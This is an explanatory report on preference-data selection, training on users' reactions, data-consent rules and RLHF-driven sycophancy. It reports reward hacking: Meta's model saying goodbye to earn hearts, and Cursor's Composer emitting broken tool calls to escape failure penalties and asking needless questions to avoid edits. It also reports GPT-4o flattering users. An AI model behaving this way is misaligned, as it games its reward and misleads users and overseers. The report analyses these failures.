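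|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.52 / 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 3.67 / 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two candidates for the best answer | 4.86 / 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A safe favourite and its closest rival | 4.86 / 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | Likely best and likely worst | 4.75 / 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
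| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 4.71 / 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst after judging all 30 | 4.93 / 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small Qwen models | 4.55 / 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For DPO, all three bandit rules did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers, as they were designed to, but a pair of excellent answers gave DPO little to learn from. The rules that select pairs with a wide gap in quality gained more than twice as much as random selection. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs produced better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs.

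The helpfulness benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, contributes a large share of these averages. Without it, DRTS still gains more than random selection (0.083 versus 0.036).

The main scores are probably somewhat too high because Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each uncertainty-based rule and chose the best using the same benchmarks. When they repeated the process with five random seeds, the average DPO gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still well above the result for random selection. But the reward model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random selection.

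The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two methods similar to DPO that use different formulas to learn from pairs. With SimPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. With IPO, random pairs gained 0.123 and DRTS 0.158. InfoMax performed very badly with IPO, and the model's score on mathematics problems fell from 0.758 to almost zero. Random selection needed a large dataset to do well with either method, so the wide-gap rules still required fewer labels.

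It is also unclear whether DPO needs active learning to benefit from wide gaps. DeltaQwen, which uses neither an ensemble nor a judge, had the highest DPO gain in the table. DRTS did better than DeltaQwen with IPO and SimPO, and it can draw on many models, which may matter in a specialised field where no single family of models is reliable. For ordinary prompts and DPO, though, a developer could get the same benefit by pairing a large model with a small one.

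### When random pairs do as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the case against active selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, and compared random selection with the two-stage rule of Muldrew and colleagues. The labellers were several reward models and versions of GPT-5. Each result is an average of three runs.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and labeller, including all six with a GPT-5 labeller. When GPT-5 labelled answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy trained on random pairs beat the starting model 54.7% of the time. The policy trained on actively chosen pairs did so only 49.0% of the time, which is no improvement over the starting model.

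It also took about 20 times as long, with each cycle of selection and training lasting 181 seconds instead of 9. The three extra minutes of computing are a large addition when a model supplies the labels, but a small one when people do.

The one possible benefit Oh and colleagues found from choosing pairs was a smaller loss of general ability, which they measured on seven standard benchmarks. Training sometimes destroyed this ability. In one run with Gemma-2B, a safety reward model rewarded shorter and shorter answers. By step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the reward model still scored them higher than the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. With this reward model, on prompts meant to test harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points of accuracy when pairs were random and none when they were chosen. With another weak reward model, it lost 12.4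 points with random pairs and 0.4 with chosen ones.

This evidence that selection prevents collapse is weak. The loss of 9.6 points has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what three runs would give if only one collapsed. On a different set of prompts, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods. In one comparison, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with chosen pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. A developer worried about collapse would do better to use a stronger reward model and check that the answers still make sense.

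Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and a different one has done better in similar conditions. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs of answers by their gradients, which describe how training on an answer would change the model's weights. It favours pairs whose two gradients differ greatly, in directions that earlier labels have not covered. The rule resembles D-optimal design but uses the policy itself instead of a fixed list of features. *ActiveDPO* compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers to make the calculation manageable. It also scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because the rule would otherwise favour answers of a particular length.

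Lin and colleagues tested the rule with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions. In each round, the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and the rule chose 50 pairs for labelling. Reward models fitted to human choices provided the labels. The rule led to higher average rewards than random selection, Muldrew's rule and a method that assumes rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features. The gap tended to be smaller for larger models, and in one test the methods ended with similar rewards.

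The experiment also helps explain why Muldrew's rule, which did well on Gemma-2B, started well on Llama-2-7B but then fell behind random selection. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shrinking supply of confident mistakes. As the implicit reward becomes more accurate, it correctly ranks more of the pairs with the largest margins.

Lin and colleagues also showed that the best data depends on the model. They trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different example answers, then gave both the same three preference datasets. The dataset that most improved one version's win rate was the worst for the other. A developer therefore can't assume that pairs chosen for one model will suit its successor.

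### What reward models and policies need

These results may differ because, as the theory suggested, the best pairs for training a reward model are not necessarily the best for training a policy. The results of Melikidze and colleagues support this. DeltaQwen produced the best data for DPO and by far the worst for a reward model, probably because a reward model trained on answers from only two models learns little about answers from others. InfoMax, by contrast, was worse than random selection for DPO on all four collections of prompts, but better for reward models on three of them, by 0.02 to 0.03. In early tests, the researchers also tried a reward model as the judge. It scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the Qwen judge (0.839 against 0.744), but policies trained on its labels were noticeably worse.

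The method of Asghari and colleagues chooses pairs differently for improving the reward model and for updating the policy. To improve the reward model, it requests labels for the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most. When it updates the policy, three quarters of the pairs it uses have very high and very low estimated rewards. The reward model scores these pairs, so they need no new labels. The study did not test swapping the two kinds of pair, so it illustrates the idea but does not prove it.

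However, the two goals do not always conflict. DRTS and DeltaUCB were much better than random selection for DPO, and about as good or better for reward models. A wide gap does not seem to harm a reward model as long as the answers come from many different sources.

The negative result of Oh and colleagues is harder to explain, because their rule selected for large gaps and trained a policy with DPO, which should have worked well. One likely reason is that the rule measured the gap with the policy's own implicit reward. This reward depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so it is zero for every answer when training begins, and a large margin soon afterwards may mean very little. The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* used features from an existing reward model already trained on other preference data. When it predicted a wide gap, the judge usually found one, but some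 of its saving in labels came from relying on preference data that other people had already collected.

The two approaches also use large predicted gaps differently: Muldrew's rule selects them to catch predictions that may be wrong, while DRTS and DeltaUCB rely on the predictions being right.

The range of available answers also matters. Oh and colleagues could choose only among the current policy's answers, which probably differed much less in quality than the answers of the 30 separate models Melikidze and colleagues used. DRTS needed some bad answers to pair with the good ones. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted it to the 15 largest models, its DPO gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest.

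A wide choice of answers can be a disadvantage when a rule selects for uncertainty. InfoMax tended to pick answers from small, older models, which were hard to predict because these models sometimes did well and often failed. A reward model trained on such answers learns about mistakes that a better policy would seldom make. The ensemble of Asghari and colleagues could choose only among the current policy's answers, so its labels always covered the kind of text that the reward model would score next. This may be why selecting by uncertainty worked well in their experiment but only slightly better than random selection in the InfoMax experiment.

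These explanations draw on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways. To test them directly, researchers could compare reward models and policies trained on pairs chosen by ensemble variance with those trained on pairs chosen for wide gaps, once using answers from a single policy and once using answers from many models.

### Simulated labellers and fixed prompts

None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here collected new labels from people, and the substitutes they used may favour some selection rules over others. The simulator of Asghari and colleagues makes each choice at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes. It has a single set of preferences, so the ensemble is never tested on a population whose groups want different things.

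The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives each answer a fixed score, so asking it again would not produce a different label. But it makes mistakes, and in one test it agreed with people on only 62.7% of comparisons. Such mistakes are most likely when two answers are close in quality. Rules that choose pairs with a wide gap in quality avoid many of them, which may partly explain those rules' advantage. Specialists who can reliably tell two good answers apart might make close comparisons more useful than they appear here.

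Another problem arises when the same model supplies the labels and evaluates the trained policy, because a policy that learns to exploit the model's errors gets a higher score. Asghari and colleagues measured win rates with the same simulator that supplied the labels, and Lin and colleagues measured average reward with the reward model that had done the labelling. Outside benchmarks, like those used by Oh and colleagues and by Melikidze and colleagues, can reveal some of this exploitation.

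Online selection would also be harder to organise with people. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and the system has to wait for each batch before it can choose the next. That is possible when a product's users supply the choices, but a data vendor that delivers once a week would need about six years. Larger batches would shorten the wait, but the system would then choose many pairs with an out-of-date model. None of these studies measured how much of the saving would remain with larger batches.

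Most of the evidence is about which answers to compare rather than which prompts are worth labelling. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues requested one label for every prompt, and both left the choice of prompts to future work. Oh and colleagues and Lin and colleagues tested rules that choose prompts as well, but neither study separates the effect of choosing prompts from the effect of choosing pairs of answers. A company with millions of user conversations and money for 20,000 labels has to leave out nearly all of its prompts before comparing any answers.

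## Products that train on their users' reactions

A company that learns from its users' reactions no longer has to ration 20,000 labels. But its users now decide which answers get a label, and most answers get no reaction.

### What an interface can record

| Signal | Who tends to supply it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The few users who bother, often after an unusually good or bad answer | Ordinary answers go unrated, and users may approve of an error |
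| Emoji reaction | Users in friendly or emotional conversations | It may reflect warmth more than accuracy |
| Choice between two answers | Users whom the product interrupts with the question | People in a hurry may choose without reading both |
| Request for a new answer | Dissatisfied users, but also those who want variety | The first answer may have been fine |
| Edit kept or undone | Nearly everyone who uses a coding or writing tool | People keep faulty work they haven't checked and delete good work when plans change |
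| Follow-up message | Users who carry on with the conversation | Many dissatisfied users simply leave |
| Return visit | Every user, days later | It depends on much more than any single answer |

The first three signals are explicit feedback and the others are implicit. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but it is rare. Users of Meta AI, the assistant built into Meta's apps, can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. The hearts cluster in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and users often give one as they say goodbye.

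Signals this rare can easily misrepresent what people use a product for. Suppose 10% of a million answers are emotional and the rest factual, and users give hearts to 0.55% of the emotional answers and 0.05% of the factual ones. The overall rate is 0.1%, as in Meta AI, but the emotional answers receive 550 of the 1,000 hearts. A reward model fitted to those hearts would learn mostly from emotional answers, which make up only a tenth of the product's use.

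Implicit signals come from many more users, but developers have to interpret them. For example, they have to work out from the text of a follow-up message whether the user is complaining, changing the subject or asking for more of the same. Slow signals are even harder to interpret. Han and colleagues warn that predicting whether users will return can be much harder than predicting whether they will like an answer, because a return visit has no clear link to any one answer.

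A user's choice between two answers is the only signal that gives a preference pair, and the only one whose timing the company controls. The company could therefore use a selection rule to decide which prompts get two answers and which two answers to show. Neither of the systems described in detail below does this, and both learn from whatever reactions they receive.

### Early systems

Companies were already collecting such signals before ChatGPT. In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down the site asked what was wrong, such as whether the message was off-topic or rude. Some users gave helpful feedback, while others tried to trick the chatbot into toxic replies. In 2023, Meta used these conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, with methods designed to learn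 from the helpful users and ignore the others. According to Han and colleagues, the training could use written criticisms as well as ratings.

Chai Research, which runs an app for talking to AI characters, reported in 2023 that it had used implicit feedback to train a reward model, which predicted from users' behaviour which replies would keep them engaged. The app generated several possible replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. These tests measured engagement, so the gains may mean that users enjoyed the conversations more or only that they found them harder to leave.

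### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that enough users give, that has a clear meaning and that correlates with long-term satisfaction. To test the last criterion, they checked whether new users of Meta AI were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how many prompts they had sent on that first day and how often they had generated images. Hearts had the strongest positive link with staying active, thumbs-up had a weaker positive link, and thumbs-down had a negative one.

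Users who already like the assistant are more likely both to give hearts and to come back, so despite the link between hearts and continued use, a model that earns more hearts may not keep more users.

### Predicting a heart

Meta's reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a user will give an answer a heart. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't apply because it compares two answers, and a heart is given to only one. P[Love] is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and its input is the answer, the latest prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation.

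Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. In real use, only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so they made hearts 100 times as common in the training data. Collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages, which limits the method to very popular products.

Every answer without a heart reaction served as a negative example. These negatives must include many good answers, because nearly all Meta AI users read answers without reacting to them.

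Separate ratings are also harder to interpret than comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, where only the answers differ. If one user gives a heart and another user, in a different conversation, does not, the cause may be the answer, the subject or something the assistant wrote earlier. To measure how much this reduces a reward model's accuracy, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's public preference pairs on helpfulness and kept one answer from each pair at random, labelling it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer in new pairs than one trained on complete pairs, and the gap narrowed with more examples.

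So separate ratings can teach a reward model to rank answers. But the test was easier than the real task, because Anthropic's crowdworkers had judged every answer in the dataset, whereas only one message in 1,000 is judged in Meta AI.

Han and colleagues also tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Part of this success may come from the conversation rather than the answer, since a user who has just written "thank you" is probably more likely to give a heart whatever the assistant replies.

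Han and colleagues avoided this problem in another check by giving ten versions of the assistant the same 10,000 prompts. They compared each version's average P[Love] score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on real users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. They suggest that a developer could use such a score, along with checks on accuracy and safety, to avoid releasing a version that users would like less. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so this check could not show whether the score stays reliable when a model is trained to raise it.

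### Training for hearts

To find out, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each used one reward model for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and another for safety (weight 0.3), both fitted to labels from trained annotators. The versions differed only in the weight on P[Love]. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest reward, while a penalty kept it close to the starting model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

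| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from users | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Meta estimates the true gain at about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. P[Love] scores rose by 33% and 18% respectively, within those ranges, so the reward model's forecasts remained fairly accurate even under direct training.

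The margins of error are probably too narrow. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and some users presumably give many hearts while most give none. If this increased the variance by just 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level. The aggressive version's gain would lose significance only if the variance were about nine times as large.

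Helpfulness fell as hearts rose. Han and colleagues report a loss of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, a noticeable loss, and the formula predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The moderate version's loss was small, with annotators predicted to prefer the baseline 52% of the time.

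The answers changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had also supplied many of the hearts in the training data. P[Love] was a poor measure of whether an answer was true, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

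It also gave some appropriate refusals low scores, since users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that taught this bias, but filtering barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety violations were still slightly more common in both versions trained for hearts. OpenAI had a related problem with user ratings in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people.

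In the clearest case of reward hacking, the model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. In one high-scoring example, the model answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline.

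Han and colleagues saw repetitive farewells only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. But the moderate version's rate of "bye" also nearly tripled, which suggests the same habit was developing more slowly. As one remedy, they propose counting P[Love] only for answers that already have a high helpfulness score, so that a farewell could earn a reward only where it made sense.

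Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with users returning, but training on them produced a model that tended to end conversations. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm long-term engagement. They measured hearts in the live test and left training for retention to future work, so it remains unknown whether more users returned as hearts increased.

### A new model every five hours

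Cursor is a code editor in which an AI agent can read files, run commands and change a program. In March 2026 the company described how it trains its own model, Composer, on the behaviour of the programmers who use it. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer quite faithfully. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate, and that learning from real sessions makes this unnecessary. Cursor had already used the technique for Tab, which suggests the next piece of code.

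The cycle runs as follows:

1. The current version of Composer works for users through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
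4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch any serious loss of ability.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and begins again.

This takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. At that pace, the 313 rounds of labelling would take about nine weeks, rather than six years with weekly deliveries.

A short cycle matters because it keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress even with fresh data. Older data would make progress harder and make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The cycle can be short because users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour.

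In a live test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error and don't describe the version used for comparison. The speed gain makes the other results harder to interpret, because people may complain less about a faster model even if its code is no better.

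### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests written in a fixed format. To clean the training data, Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. This meant the model could keep its attempt at a difficult task out of the data by writing an invalid call.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken tool call removes the example from training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. In this simple case, a broken call earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely and never discouraged broken calls, so Composer began to produce them on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed the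 problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

In the other hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. This was harder to recognise because a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could earn a penalty, but a question could not, even when Composer asked too many. The rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

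Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also makes it easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object. Jackson and colleagues see each hack as a kind of bug report on the reward. Their argument is persuasive only if users' objections count in the reward. When Cursor discarded the broken tool calls, it also discarded users' reactions to them. In Meta's experiment, real users rewarded a habit that made the assistant less useful.

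Jackson and colleagues expect that as tasks get longer, users will return to an agent only every few hours. This would provide fewer but clearer judgements, since each would apply to a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. A five-hour cycle would be harder to sustain, because some of the feedback would arrive after the next version was already in use. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on how their own programmers work.

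SpaceX completed an all-stock purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on August 14, 2026, at a value of $60 billion, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026).

### What company reports can establish

Live tests with random assignment provide strong evidence for narrow claims. The three versions in Meta's experiment differed only in the weight their training gave to P[Love], so the weight must have caused any real difference in hearts. Cursor also calls its comparison an A/B test, a term that normally implies random assignment. But without knowing what the older version was, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on users' reactions rather than other changes.

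Neither report shows that users' reactions are a better source of training data than paid annotators. Showing this would require training two models in the same way, one on user signals and the other on annotators' labels, with equal spending on each. Meta only added hearts to a system that already learned from annotators, and the annotator-based helpfulness score went down.

The measures also do not fully reflect what users ultimately want. Users may give a heart to a false answer, and code that stays in a program for a day may contain a fault that appears months later. Detecting such errors would take specialists or a much longer follow-up.

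Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. Meta also removed the numbers from its graph comparing P[Love] scores with users' actual heart reactions. The reports of reward hacking are more credible than the reported gains, since a company has little reason to invent failures in its own product. But readers can't tell from these reports how often such failures go unnoticed.

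### Permission to train on chats

Meta's study used conversations with identifying details removed, under its platform's terms of service. Four companies' terms for personal accounts appear in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and, for the European Union, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). The table gives the rules as of mid-2026, except Meta's, which come from an April 2025 statement last updated in March 2026.

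| Company | Chats it may train on | Chats it leaves out | What happens when a user sends feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations and tasks in Codex, its coding agent, unless the user opts out | Temporary chats, and new chats after opting out | It may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| Anthropic | Claude chats and coding sessions, if the user's setting allows it | Incognito chats | It stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
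| Google | Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on | Temporary chats, and chats while the setting is off | Even with the setting off, it may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| Meta (EU) | Questions and other messages to Meta AI | Private messages with friends and family, unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI | No separate rule in the statement |

Under the feedback rules, tapping thumbs-down on one answer can share the whole conversation with the company. People who have opted out at OpenAI or Google may still contribute the conversations they choose to rate, so the companies receive data from them mainly when they are unusually pleased or annoyed.

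Default settings probably strongly affect how many people take part. OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to *What if I want to keep my history on*, but leaves it off for business customers. Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had turned this on. In 2025 it added a new setting and required existing users to choose by October 8 to keep using Claude, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025). The company describes this as a choice to allow training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out because the new terms permit training unless the user disables it.

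Anthropic may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train models that help enforce its rules, even if the user has chosen not to allow training on their chats. If the user does allow training, Anthropic can keep those chats on its systems for five years.

According to its terms, Google also pays people to read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. If a user deletes a chat that a reviewer has already read, Google still keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years.

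In the EU, Meta's legal basis for training AI on personal data is "legitimate interests", which does not require prior consent but gives people a right to object. The Hamburg Data Protection Authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that Meta provides forms for objecting. Meta also trains on adults' public posts and comments, and the regulator notes that Meta uses the data for its Llama models, which work outside its own apps.

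### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

A company that stores conversations for training may later sell them or go bankrupt. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters that may act as friends, partners or therapists, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. The sale was to include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them minors'. It also covered internet addresses, location data and the risk scores the company had assigned to some users (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

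In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to reject the terms. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that people had written as minors or that contained sensitive details. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, added that Character.AI had promised users it would not sell their data. The proposed terms would not have required the buyer to honour requests to delete data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*.

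The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Dupré (2026) named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The assets for sale also included the AI models and training datasets. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models, because they may derive from data the company had no right to collect or use. On this view, removing the chat logs from the sale would not be enough, since the models might still retain what they had learned from the logs.

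On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The exclusion met one of the states' main demands but left unclear what would happen to chats that users now over 18 had written as minors. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

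## How user approval can reward flattery

Users give hearts to farewells, and they also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. This tendency contributed to a serious failure at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained such updates. Several reward signals scored each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

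The weights matter because rewards can rank the same answers differently. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one leads by 0.2.

The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that these users were also more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against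 the good evaluation and A/B test results, and it chose to launch.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

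The two accounts differ on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Neither account separates the effects of the individual changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

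OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and offer an early trial that users could opt into. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

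### When training raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a false claim. In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses, wrongly, that it can. Suppose the starting model writes 100 answers, which the reward model scores as follows:

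| | Reward of 2 | Reward of 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Corrects the user | 7 | 63 | 70 |

Agreeing answers make up 30% of all answers but 59% of those with the top score. RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. At β = 1, an answer with a reward of 2 has its probability multiplied by 7.4 before rescaling. The agreeing answers then have a combined weight of 94 and the correcting ones 115, so the model agrees 45% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, it agrees 56% of the time. Without RLHF, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives an agreeing answer 57% of the time.

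In general, agreement rises exactly when the average of e^(reward/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. If training changes the model only slightly, this amounts to comparing average rewards. Stronger training gives more weight to rare, very high scores, which can reverse the result. Suppose half of the answers agree, all with a reward of 1, while one correction in ten has a reward of 5 and the rest have 0. Agreement rises from 50% to 51% at β = 10 but falls to 15% at β = 1, where the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing answers.

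The effect of the reward also depends on the starting model, and is small if that model already knows the answer and sticks to it. With the average scores in the table, a model that agreed with the false claim 1% of the time before training would agree about 2% of the time after training at β = 1.

The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. It depends on how lopsided the results are as well as how often each side wins, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns a lopsided result into a large difference in reward. If 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% do so only 1% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of these comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of the corrections, by about 0.09.

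People may favour answers that agree with a mistaken belief because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more bias when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as is usual when users rate their own chats. The researchers have not tested this prediction.

### How common the bias is

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used a large set of factual questions, each accompanied by a user's mistake or challenge. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave a correction, then scored them with public reward models trained on human preferences. The answers that agreed had a higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts.

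When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, agreement rose with the number of candidates on these prompts and fell on the others. This supports the theory, though they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and choose the answers. The 30% to 40% figure may also partly reflect style, since the instructions used to produce agreement could have made those answers sound more encouraging.

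Human preference data show a weaker pattern. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three public datasets by how strongly they agreed with the user. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

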